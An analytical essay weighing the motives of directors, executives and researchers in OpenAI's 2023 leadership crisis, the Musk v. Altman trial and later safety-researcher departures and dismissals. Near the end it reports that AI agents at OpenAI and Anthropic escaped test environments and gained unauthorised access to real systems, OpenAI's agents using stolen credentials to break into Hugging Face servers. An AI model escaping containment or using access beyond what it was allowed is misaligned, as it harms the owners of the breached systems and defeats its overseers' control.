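Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He attributed the removal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). California Insider quoted him as saying that he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity" and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Wang reported that he also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

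Only Altman knows first-hand what he intended, but he also had the most to gain from being believed. His explanation is a better answer to the charge of lying than to the concern about oversight. If he and the directors misunderstood each other, the directors may well have been working from wrong information, whoever was to blame.

Musk's lawyer also played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman added that the same board had technically rehired him.

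The court did not have to decide which account of the removal was right. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust when they restructured OpenAI, and had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury heard about the events of November 2023 mainly because they bore on Altman's credibility and on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

The jury did not decide the merits of those claims either. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

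OpenAI won the case, but the court made no finding on whether Altman had been honest with the directors or why they had dismissed him. The testimony is still useful because the witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers could challenge them, though neither the jury nor the judge resolved the contradictions in it.

After the verdict, Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. A successful appeal would revive a dispute about OpenAI's charitable assets, which a court could decide without ruling on why four directors dismissed Altman.

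## Competitive and personal motives, and how to weigh them

Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* spent a good deal of time on what the witnesses had to gain. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever what his OpenAI shares were worth. Both were looking for a competing interest, meaning a commercial, financial or personal stake that could explain an act that concern about safety could also explain.

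An allegation can be true even if the person making it has a competitive or personal interest in it. If the screenshots in Sutskever's memo are genuine, they are evidence of what people wrote, whether or not Murati wanted Altman's job. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a person's word for something, or want to predict what that person would do on another board.

### How to test a stated motive

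Private records from the time are usually the best evidence, because people write them before they need to defend themselves. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes dozens of texts that Murati and Altman exchanged on the night of 19 November 2023. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She had talked to the directors herself, and nobody had yet sued over any of this. Her message suggests that they worried about who would control very powerful AI, although she was paraphrasing people whose decision she hoped to reverse.

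Giving something up is also good evidence of sincerity, since someone who only pretended to care about safety would normally avoid doing so. But only losses the person expected should count, so a director who never imagined a staff revolt should get no credit for risking one.

Timing helps in judging motives when a concern came before the interest that might explain it, but much less when both arose together, as they did for Toner in October 2023.

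Benefiting from an executive's dismissal is, on its own, weak evidence of motive, though critics ask about it most often. Removing a powerful executive nearly always benefits somebody, and people often benefit from things they would have done anyway. How a person treated the alternatives is better evidence, because someone worried mainly about safety should welcome any remedy that deals with the danger, even one that brings them no advantage. The directors tried neither an inquiry nor paid leave. This counts against them, but only slightly, because they feared that Altman would use the time to defeat them.

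A person's later conduct can be informative about their motives if they keep pursuing the concern after it stops being useful to them. But later conduct also depends on later events, such as a new company or a lawsuit.

### A worked example, and the problem of mixed motives

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact favours one motive over another. It is the probability of the fact under the first motive divided by its probability under the second. A ratio well above 1 favours the first motive, a ratio well below 1 favours the second, and a ratio near 1 favours neither. To update a belief, an observer multiplies their starting odds by the ratio.

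Suppose a director owns a company that competes with the AI developer she oversees. She votes to dismiss the developer's chief executive and says her reason is safety. The numbers in this example are invented. An observer initially thinks safety and business are equally likely to be her motive, odds of 1 to 1. The observer then finds an email she wrote a year before her company became a competitor, complaining about skipped safety reviews. If 60 percent of directors with a safety motive would have written such an email, and 20 percent of those with a business motive, the email is three times as likely if her motive was safety (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3). The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of 75 percent.

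Next the observer learns that her company gained customers after the dismissal. The company would have gained them whatever her reasons were, so the probability of this gain is the same under both motives. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change, even though the gain sounds damaging.

An observer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the facts are independent given the motive. If two emails about the same skipped review each have a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is not 9. Lawsuits also introduce selection bias, because each side's lawyers search thousands of pages for facts that suit them.

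The calculation also assumed that the director had only one motive. Suppose she might have cared about both safety and her business, and that 60 percent of directors with both motives would also have left such an email. If the observer starts by treating the three possibilities as equally likely, the email changes the probabilities to 43 percent for safety alone, 43 percent for both, and 14 percent for business alone. A purely commercial motive becomes much less likely, but neither this email nor any number of similar ones would help the observer distinguish a pure safety motive from a mixed one.

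Mixed motives are common, and people sometimes admit to them. Brockman once asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" In a deposition quoted by Heath, he said that OpenAI's mission had been his primary consideration and money a secondary one that "definitely mattered". The diary is good evidence that he wanted the money, but it doesn't help much in judging whether he cared about it more than the mission.

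For a board decision, a more useful question is whether the director would have voted the same way without the competing interest. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but the question accounts for a director who had a selfish reason to act and would have acted anyway.

### Toner's paper and her connections

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published an academic paper on how governments and companies can use costly actions to make their intentions about AI believable. It portrayed Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI. In his deposition, Sutskever called this a strange thing for Toner to do. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI board member.

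Sam Altman's objection to Helen Toner's paper had some merit. Outside directors don't usually criticise their own company in print while praising a competitor, and she could have raised her concerns in the boardroom. But she worked at a research centre and had no shares to protect, and a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission rather than its reputation.

According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. McCauley denied saying this, so the dispute soon became about Altman's honesty.

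This episode gave Toner a personal reason to vote against Altman, since he was trying to remove her and won Sutskever's support for a time. The board dismissed Altman within weeks. But a director who cared only about oversight would also have objected to a chief executive misrepresenting one colleague to expel another, so the timing fits both motives about equally well. Toner's conduct in April 2023 is more helpful for telling them apart, because she resisted Altman's proposal to remove D'Angelo even though her own seat was not in question.

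No one has identified much that she gained. She lost her seat, and she later described a company lawyer's attempt to pressure her as an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). These consequences are only modest evidence of sincerity, because she may not have expected them when she voted.

Eddy pursued a different suspicion in her questions to Sutskever. Toner once had links with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, as did Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever believed Karnofsky had also been connected with Anthropic at some point, but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

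Toner would not have gained anything through these connections if OpenAI had failed. They suggest that she knew people who shared Anthropic's outlook, but concern about AI safety was common in those circles, so someone with a sincere safety motive would be just as likely to know such people as someone who favoured Anthropic.

Some have also blamed Altman's removal on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI risk. In *OpenAI*, a commentary on Sutskever's deposition, thezvi argues that Altman's side made the movement a scapegoat for what was mostly a dispute about lying and management. Sutskever's testimony supports this, since he had been considering the removal for at least a year and had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley. The independent directors still mattered, because he could not remove Altman without their votes.

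### The call with Anthropic

The weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. In his deposition, Sutskever dated this to Saturday 18 November but said it could have been Sunday. By his account, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person whom Sutskever could not remember. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

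Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the merger but raised practical difficulties. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner struck him as the most supportive, although he could not say definitely that anyone had argued for the merger. The discussions were extremely brief and ended because of the obstacles Anthropic had raised, though he did not know what those were.

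When the deposition became public in November 2025, Toner called this part of his account false in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she had not arranged the call and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger. In testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, she said the directors had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Field and Lopatto reported. These statements are compatible, because a director can consider a merger without supporting one, but they don't establish who arranged the call.

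Anthropic does not appear to have given its own account on the record. The closest available account is a November 2023 report by The Information, a technology news site, based on one unnamed person with direct knowledge. According to the report, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, and the merger was part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, but he quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. The reporter, Palazzolo, wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the idea "didn't get very far".

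This account and Sutskever's differ on how keen Anthropic was, but both could be right. Amodei might have refused to leave Anthropic for OpenAI but still been interested in leading the two companies together.

The evidence points against the most damaging interpretation, that the directors were acting in a rival's interest. Anthropic would have gained a great deal by taking over its biggest competitor. But if the directors had removed Altman for Anthropic's benefit, they would probably have talked to Anthropic beforehand and had Amodei ready to take over. Instead, they appointed Murati and expected a smooth transition. When Eddy asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November, Sutskever had heard speculation but had no direct confirmation. Anthropic also raised the obstacles that ended the talks, whereas a company intent on a takeover would have tried to get around them.

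An emergency search for leadership explains the timing better. That Saturday, Murati was unwilling to continue, and the directors were already looking for someone else. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an automated summary of a news report, places the merger discussion on a late-night call while OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. The summary is a poor source, but this detail fits what Sutskever said about the executives' warnings.

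A shared view of safety helps to explain why the directors considered Anthropic in particular. According to a later article in The Information, the Amodeis had left OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company, given the technology's pace and risks. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values. But the directors can't have treated that shared view as essential, because they also approached Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, who came from software and data businesses.

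It seems most likely that the directors were desperate for a leader and turned to Anthropic partly because they trusted its approach to safety. Commercial interest may explain some of Anthropic's excitement, but there is little evidence that it influenced the vote to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever was not a neutral witness to these events. Dario Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, and the merger would have put him in charge of the company where Sutskever was chief scientist. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had opposed the merger, he answered, "I just didn't want to."

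### Sutskever's rivalry, shares and new company

Sutskever had a personal grievance against Altman. In his memo he complained that Altman had undermined him and set Jakub Pachocki against him. Pachocki was head of research by the time Altman was removed, so he and Sutskever could both claim to direct OpenAI's scientific work. With Altman gone, Sutskever could have hoped for more authority.

But the rivalry probably did not start Sutskever's effort to remove Altman. He had been thinking about it since the autumn of 2022 or earlier. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". If the trouble with Pachocki came later, it could only have strengthened a view he already held.

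In private messages from 2022, Sutskever complained to colleagues that OpenAI was not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI, a company that released its models openly. He also said he felt "betrayed" when Reid Hoffman, then an OpenAI director, founded a direct competitor. Sutskever may have wanted OpenAI to win because he thought it was more careful than its rivals, but he plainly cared about competition as well as safety.

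He held about $4 billion in vested equity, and the removal nearly made it worthless. Knowingly risking that much would have been the strongest evidence of his sincerity, but he had not foreseen the staff revolt, so he probably did not realise how much he was risking.

By the time Sutskever changed sides, he almost certainly knew that his shares were at risk. He has said that he was trying to save OpenAI, not his shares. Someone trying to save either $4 billion or the mission would have signed the staff letter, so we can't tell from his signature which he was trying to save.

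The shares also affect how to read his testimony. He put their value at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He stood by his accusations against Altman even though this went against his own financial interest, which makes that part more credible. His criticism of the board's process helped the company he partly owned, but WilmerHale reached a similar judgement, so this criticism does not depend on his word.

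Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, the same year. When Molo asked him what the company was for, he said "a new and different kind of research" and didn't mention safety, but one short answer to a hostile lawyer is weak evidence. The company gives him a reason to want OpenAI to do badly, but his OpenAI shares give him a much stronger reason to want it to do well. He founded the company only after the removal had failed, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted in November 2023.

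### Murati's dealings with both sides

The obvious reason to suspect Murati of ambition is that Altman's removal made her interim chief executive, but she told the board the next day that she could not continue, and then worked to get him back.

Murati worked actively to reverse Altman's removal. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts in about 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. She told him what was happening in a meeting the directors would not let him join, and said she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". The texts also indicate that she had rehired him herself. She told Nadella she was not putting her name on the directors' Sunday statement. On Monday she told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign, and asked Nadella for a public show of support so that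 researchers would not leave for Google or Musk. Her signature was the first on the staff letter.

Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the removal. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati explained her conduct by saying that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Murati could have wanted the directors to restrain Altman without wanting them to dismiss him. The list of complaints she sent him in September 2022 supports this. She wrote that "constant panic" was producing chaos, that managers had to keep changing priorities, and that Altman did not care how OpenAI reached its target of $100 million in revenue. She also proposed remedies, such as getting information from her directly and using official channels, so she presumably hoped to keep working with him.

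Sutskever's testimony that they had long discussed removing Altman is harder to fit with this. She may have listened without agreeing, or she may have favoured removal until she saw how the staff reacted. Her silence in front of her colleagues also looks like self-protection, since she could have opposed the dismissal and still told them that her complaints had contributed to it.

When Mira Murati gave evidence, she was chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, as Harrison Dupré notes, so she had a commercial reason to damage OpenAI's leader. But she had made much the same complaints in 2022, when she worked for him and had no rival company. They are therefore hard to dismiss as a competitor's invention, even if her reasons for changing sides remain doubtful.

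### D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo had the clearest commercial conflict of the four. His company, Quora, ran Poe, a chatbot service that competed with ChatGPT for users but relied on models from OpenAI and some of OpenAI's competitors. He might have benefited if OpenAI had become slightly weaker, but if it had collapsed, Poe would have lost some of its best models.

Toner testified, in a deposition quoted by Heath, that the directors had decided a conflict of interest would be unacceptable if it meant close involvement with a company training its own advanced models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora did not train such models, so Toner was surprised when Altman emailed in April 2023 that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. She later learned that the only objection to Poe that Altman had raised with D'Angelo was that it used Anthropic's models.

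Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. She was D'Angelo's ally, and a less sympathetic director might have thought the board's limit too lenient. Someone who sells a competing product can learn useful things in a boardroom without training any models. Boards usually handle this by keeping such a director out of particular decisions.

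D'Angelo's conduct during and after the crisis is much more likely if he wanted OpenAI to survive than if he wanted to damage a competitor. On the Sunday, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board. D'Angelo later served with the directors who concluded that Altman was the right leader. This doesn't prove he was disinterested, because remaining on the board also kept him close to a company that mattered to his own.

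### Altman's interest in a weak board

Every chief executive has some reason to prefer a board that doesn't interfere, and the former directors alleged that Altman acted on his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) summarises Toner's testimony as describing a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight.

Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to former congressman Will Hurd's campaign, while expecting Hurd to return to the board. She saw this as "total disregard for the board's independence". A director who had accepted that much money might well find it awkward to vote against Altman. But Altman told the board about the plan, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to buy a director's vote, and he dropped it when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo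 objected.

Altman also held stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, which he chaired until recently. Shivon Zilis testified that a possible deal with Helion had worried her when she was a director, because Altman and Brockman had both invested in it and it had no product yet. A well-informed board could have stopped a bad deal with one of these companies. Altman said in his deposition that a conflicts committee at OpenAI tracked his investments. If the committee worked properly, he had less to gain from keeping the directors uninformed.

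Altman was also under commercial pressure. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. The filing is partisan, but Murati's list of complaints from 2022 mentions the same revenue target. A board that delayed products for safety reviews could have endangered that money, so Altman had a reason to keep directors out of release decisions even if he did not expect a product to be dangerous.

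None of this establishes that he deceived the directors to protect his freedom of action. He could have sincerely believed that OpenAI would serve its mission best if he ran it without interference from people he considered inexperienced. A chief executive with that belief would resist oversight in much the same way as one who only wanted power. During the crisis he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". By then he had Microsoft's backing, so he would not have lost much by leaving.

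McCauley worried about Altman's influence on the board that replaced hers. She testified that he had proposed Bret Taylor as a director before the crisis. She also recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor, Taylor raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Taylor later helped oversee the WilmerHale review. His openness counts in his favour, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But the review would have been more convincing under someone Altman had never recommended.

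### Motives in the courtroom

Musk, whose lawyers made much of this evidence public, runs xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI in 2025 and has called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler". Altman testified that in OpenAI's early years Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. Zilis's emails from that period support the claim about Tesla.

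In the lawsuit, Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit and to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He would not have received the money himself, which is some evidence of a public motive. But removing the leaders of a competitor and taking $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft would have been very good for xAI.

OpenAI made that argument in a countersuit in April 2025. It accused Musk of "bad-faith tactics" and of trying "nonstop" to slow its business for his own benefit, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had its own interests to defend, since it was raising billions of dollars and preparing for a possible stock market listing at a valuation of around a trillion dollars. Jurors who saw the 2023 directors as careless, or as friends of Anthropic, would think better of the chief executive whom investors were backing.

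Many of the people who spoke about Altman's character had something at stake. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then moved to Anthropic, said in a 2025 court filing that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone". Achiam worked for Altman, but he had publicly criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, which suggests that he does not defend the company automatically. David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards, was charging Musk $1,500 an hour.

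Zilis had the closest ties to a party in the case. Musk's lawyers represented her, and KTVU's *Live updates* notes that she had kept her romantic relationship with Musk secret from Altman and Brockman. Her testimony about the board's alarm over ChatGPT helped Musk's case. Shortly after Altman was dismissed, however, she had texted him that she had no idea what was going on and cared about him "as a person first and foremost". She could have been alarmed about ChatGPT and still felt sorry for him, but the message suggests she had not expected the board to dismiss him over it.

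## Senior researchers who challenge leadership without a vote

Murati could tell OpenAI's directors what she thought of Altman, but she had no vote on whether he stayed. Most senior researchers who distrust their chief executive are in the same position. Sutskever had a vote because he was a director as well as chief scientist, but he still waited at least a year for enough votes to remove Altman.

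### What a researcher can do instead

A researcher who would be hard to replace can bargain, for example by agreeing to stay only if the company gives safety work more computing power or gives them control of the research division. If this succeeds, it changes the company from inside without a public fight. But the chief executive can stall, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a researcher who demands authority in the name of safety is acting out of ordinary ambition. The company also has little reason to agree unless the researcher is willing to leave.

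Appealing to the directors is the only route that can lead directly to the chief executive's dismissal, as it did in 2023. The danger is that the person complained about will find out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with some directors. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he says the memo was a major reason. He also says he had refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023, according to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*. thezvi cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, and OpenAI has denied dismissing him for raising concerns with the board.

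A researcher can also resign and say why. This can reach a very large audience, but the researcher loses access to internal information, so what they know soon goes out of date. Their departure also leaves fewer people inside who are likely to object next time. If 10 of a company's 100 researchers share a worry and six of them resign over it, the share of worried researchers falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent (4 of 94).

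A researcher who founds a rival company gains control over how at least one developer behaves. But the founder needs money from investors, and the new company adds a competitor to a race that may have worried the researcher in the first place. Any criticism of the old employer then also helps the founder's business.

Finally, researchers can talk to outsiders. An independent evaluator can check their claims if the company grants access, and legislators can question executives and pass laws, but neither can dismiss a chief executive. Researchers who do this risk breaking confidentiality rules or being accused of it.

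### Dario Amodei's group leaves OpenAI, 2020

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic the following year. The group had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to run an AI company, but accounts differ on exactly what they disagreed about.

Anthropic's founders have said they left OpenAI over safety. They expected AI to become very powerful and wanted a company that would develop it more cautiously. A second explanation is that they objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in September 2020. Dario Amodei rejected this explanation in a 2024 podcast interview. He recalled a lot of discussion about how to structure the deal, but pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself.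 He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own.

Sutskever's deposition also describes a struggle over power. He testified that Amodei wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman should have rejected these conditions "outright". But Sutskever also said he did not know precisely what the conditions were. He was hardly impartial, since the heading in his memo was "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" and Amodei's demand would have put Amodei in charge of Sutskever's own field.

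The power struggle and the safety account can both be true. A researcher would want control of OpenAI's research whether he thought the company was careless and wanted to change it or simply wanted to be in charge. The demand to fire Brockman sounds more like a personal quarrel, but Amodei may have thought Brockman was the main obstacle. If Sutskever is right, the bargaining failed without Altman either accepting or rejecting the conditions.

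Amodei gave up one of the most senior research jobs in the field for a start-up with no product, where he gained the authority he had reportedly sought at OpenAI. He also became extremely rich, but he could not have counted on that in 2020, so his wealth is weak evidence of why he left.

The group created a developer it could run in its own way. When Amodei left, OpenAI said his new project would probably focus more on research and less on products. By September 2026, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were competing intensely and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic still presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. But by leaving, its founders had given OpenAI a powerful competitor and another reason to hurry. They had also given up any direct say over what OpenAI did, though in November 2023 its directors considered bringing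 Amodei back to run it.

### The superalignment resignations, May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both announced their departures in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

Leike explained his reasons publicly, writing that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Both men therefore accepted, at least in public, that the safety work was unfinished, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI was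 giving it enough priority.

Sutskever gave no such reason. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial under Altman and his colleagues. He testified in 2025 that he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists him among the insiders who had sounded the alarm before. That fairly describes his memo to the directors, but not his resignation. He may have been polite because he still held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, or because he had already fought Altman once and lost.

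Leike also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. People familiar with the team told reporters in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

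The wording of the promise makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so had promised the team 20 units over four years. Spread evenly, that would have been about 4 units in the team's first ten months. OpenAI could also have kept its promise by providing almost nothing at first and most of the 20 units in the last year. But it dissolved the team after ten months, so the team could never receive the rest.

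In August 2024, after several US senators had asked about the promise, Altman described it differently, saying OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That might be a larger amount, but it covers much more than superalignment, and OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept either version of the promise.

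Leike had more to lose by speaking than by leaving quietly, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. But he joined Anthropic to do similar work less than two weeks after his public criticism. This gave him an interest in Anthropic's reputation, though a safety researcher who had fallen out with OpenAI would probably have gone there anyway. Sutskever gained the freedom to run his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and kept a large stake in OpenAI.

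OpenAI responded to the criticism on 28 May by announcing a Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat described as an attempt to meet the concerns on the company's own terms. Altman initially sat on the committee, so he helped oversee his own safety decisions. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation for raising concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

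In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked OpenAI whether it let independent experts test its systems before release and whether it followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers. Both subjects came up again in the dismissals of 2026.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from very large amounts of data. So he knew firsthand how the companies made their models more capable, but he was not in charge of making them safe.

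Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", a suspicion sceptics often raise when AI companies call their own products dangerous.

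These accusations differ from those OpenAI's directors made in 2023. Coxon's main complaint was that the companies were moving too fast, and he did not base it on a claim that a chief executive had lied to a board or concealed a particular incident. That made it hard to refute or verify. Readers had some relevant facts, because both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both had paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

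Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was speaking for himself, but he was better placed than Coxon to judge the state of Anthropic's safety research. His reply supports Coxon's claim about the danger more than the claim about motives, since a company can lack a plan because the problem is hard.

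Coxon appears to have lost money by resigning when he did. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Anthropic was about to go public, so the options could have been worth a great deal. Coxon must have known the vesting date, whereas Sutskever did not expect a staff revolt when he put his shares at risk in 2023, so Coxon's loss is better evidence of sincerity. Coxon also became famous overnight, which can be valuable, but someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and had the options as well.

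Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Within days, according to The News International, three senators with very different views on AI were supporting the same legislation. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." It is hard to know how much Coxon contributed to this, because the testing incidents had already alarmed politicians.

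Coxon then took his case to legislators. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited him to a hearing on 5 October. He stood by his warning in his testimony, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The council was considering bills that would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances and would require outside checks on some systems before anyone used them in the city.

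OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the hearing only after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them, a threat that a resigning researcher cannot make. Anthropic could ignore Coxon's posts, but a few weeks after he left, it was sending Logan Graham, a senior employee whose team tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to answer questions at the same hearing. Still, a city council can only regulate what happens in its city, and nothing it was considering would have changed who ran Anthropic.

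### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, worked on safety inside the company. They had not resigned in protest or campaigned publicly against Altman, and much of the dispute is about how they dealt with people outside the company.

It followed a serious security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

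On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had helped lead a programme on the safety case for its models. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, saying that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

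OpenAI did not publish the policies it cited or say what information the researchers had mishandled. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company did not connect this to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. His job does not settle much by itself, because someone employed to talk to an evaluator can still tell it things he has agreed to keep secret. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that the rules were unclear because the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". If so, it is hard to see how Korbak could have violated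 a "clear" policy, unless OpenAI means an older rule that applied to everyone.

Wang's case seems to have little to do with METR. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Messages from both accounts then appeared together in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI should be able to check most of this from her request to the IT department and her message to the executive.

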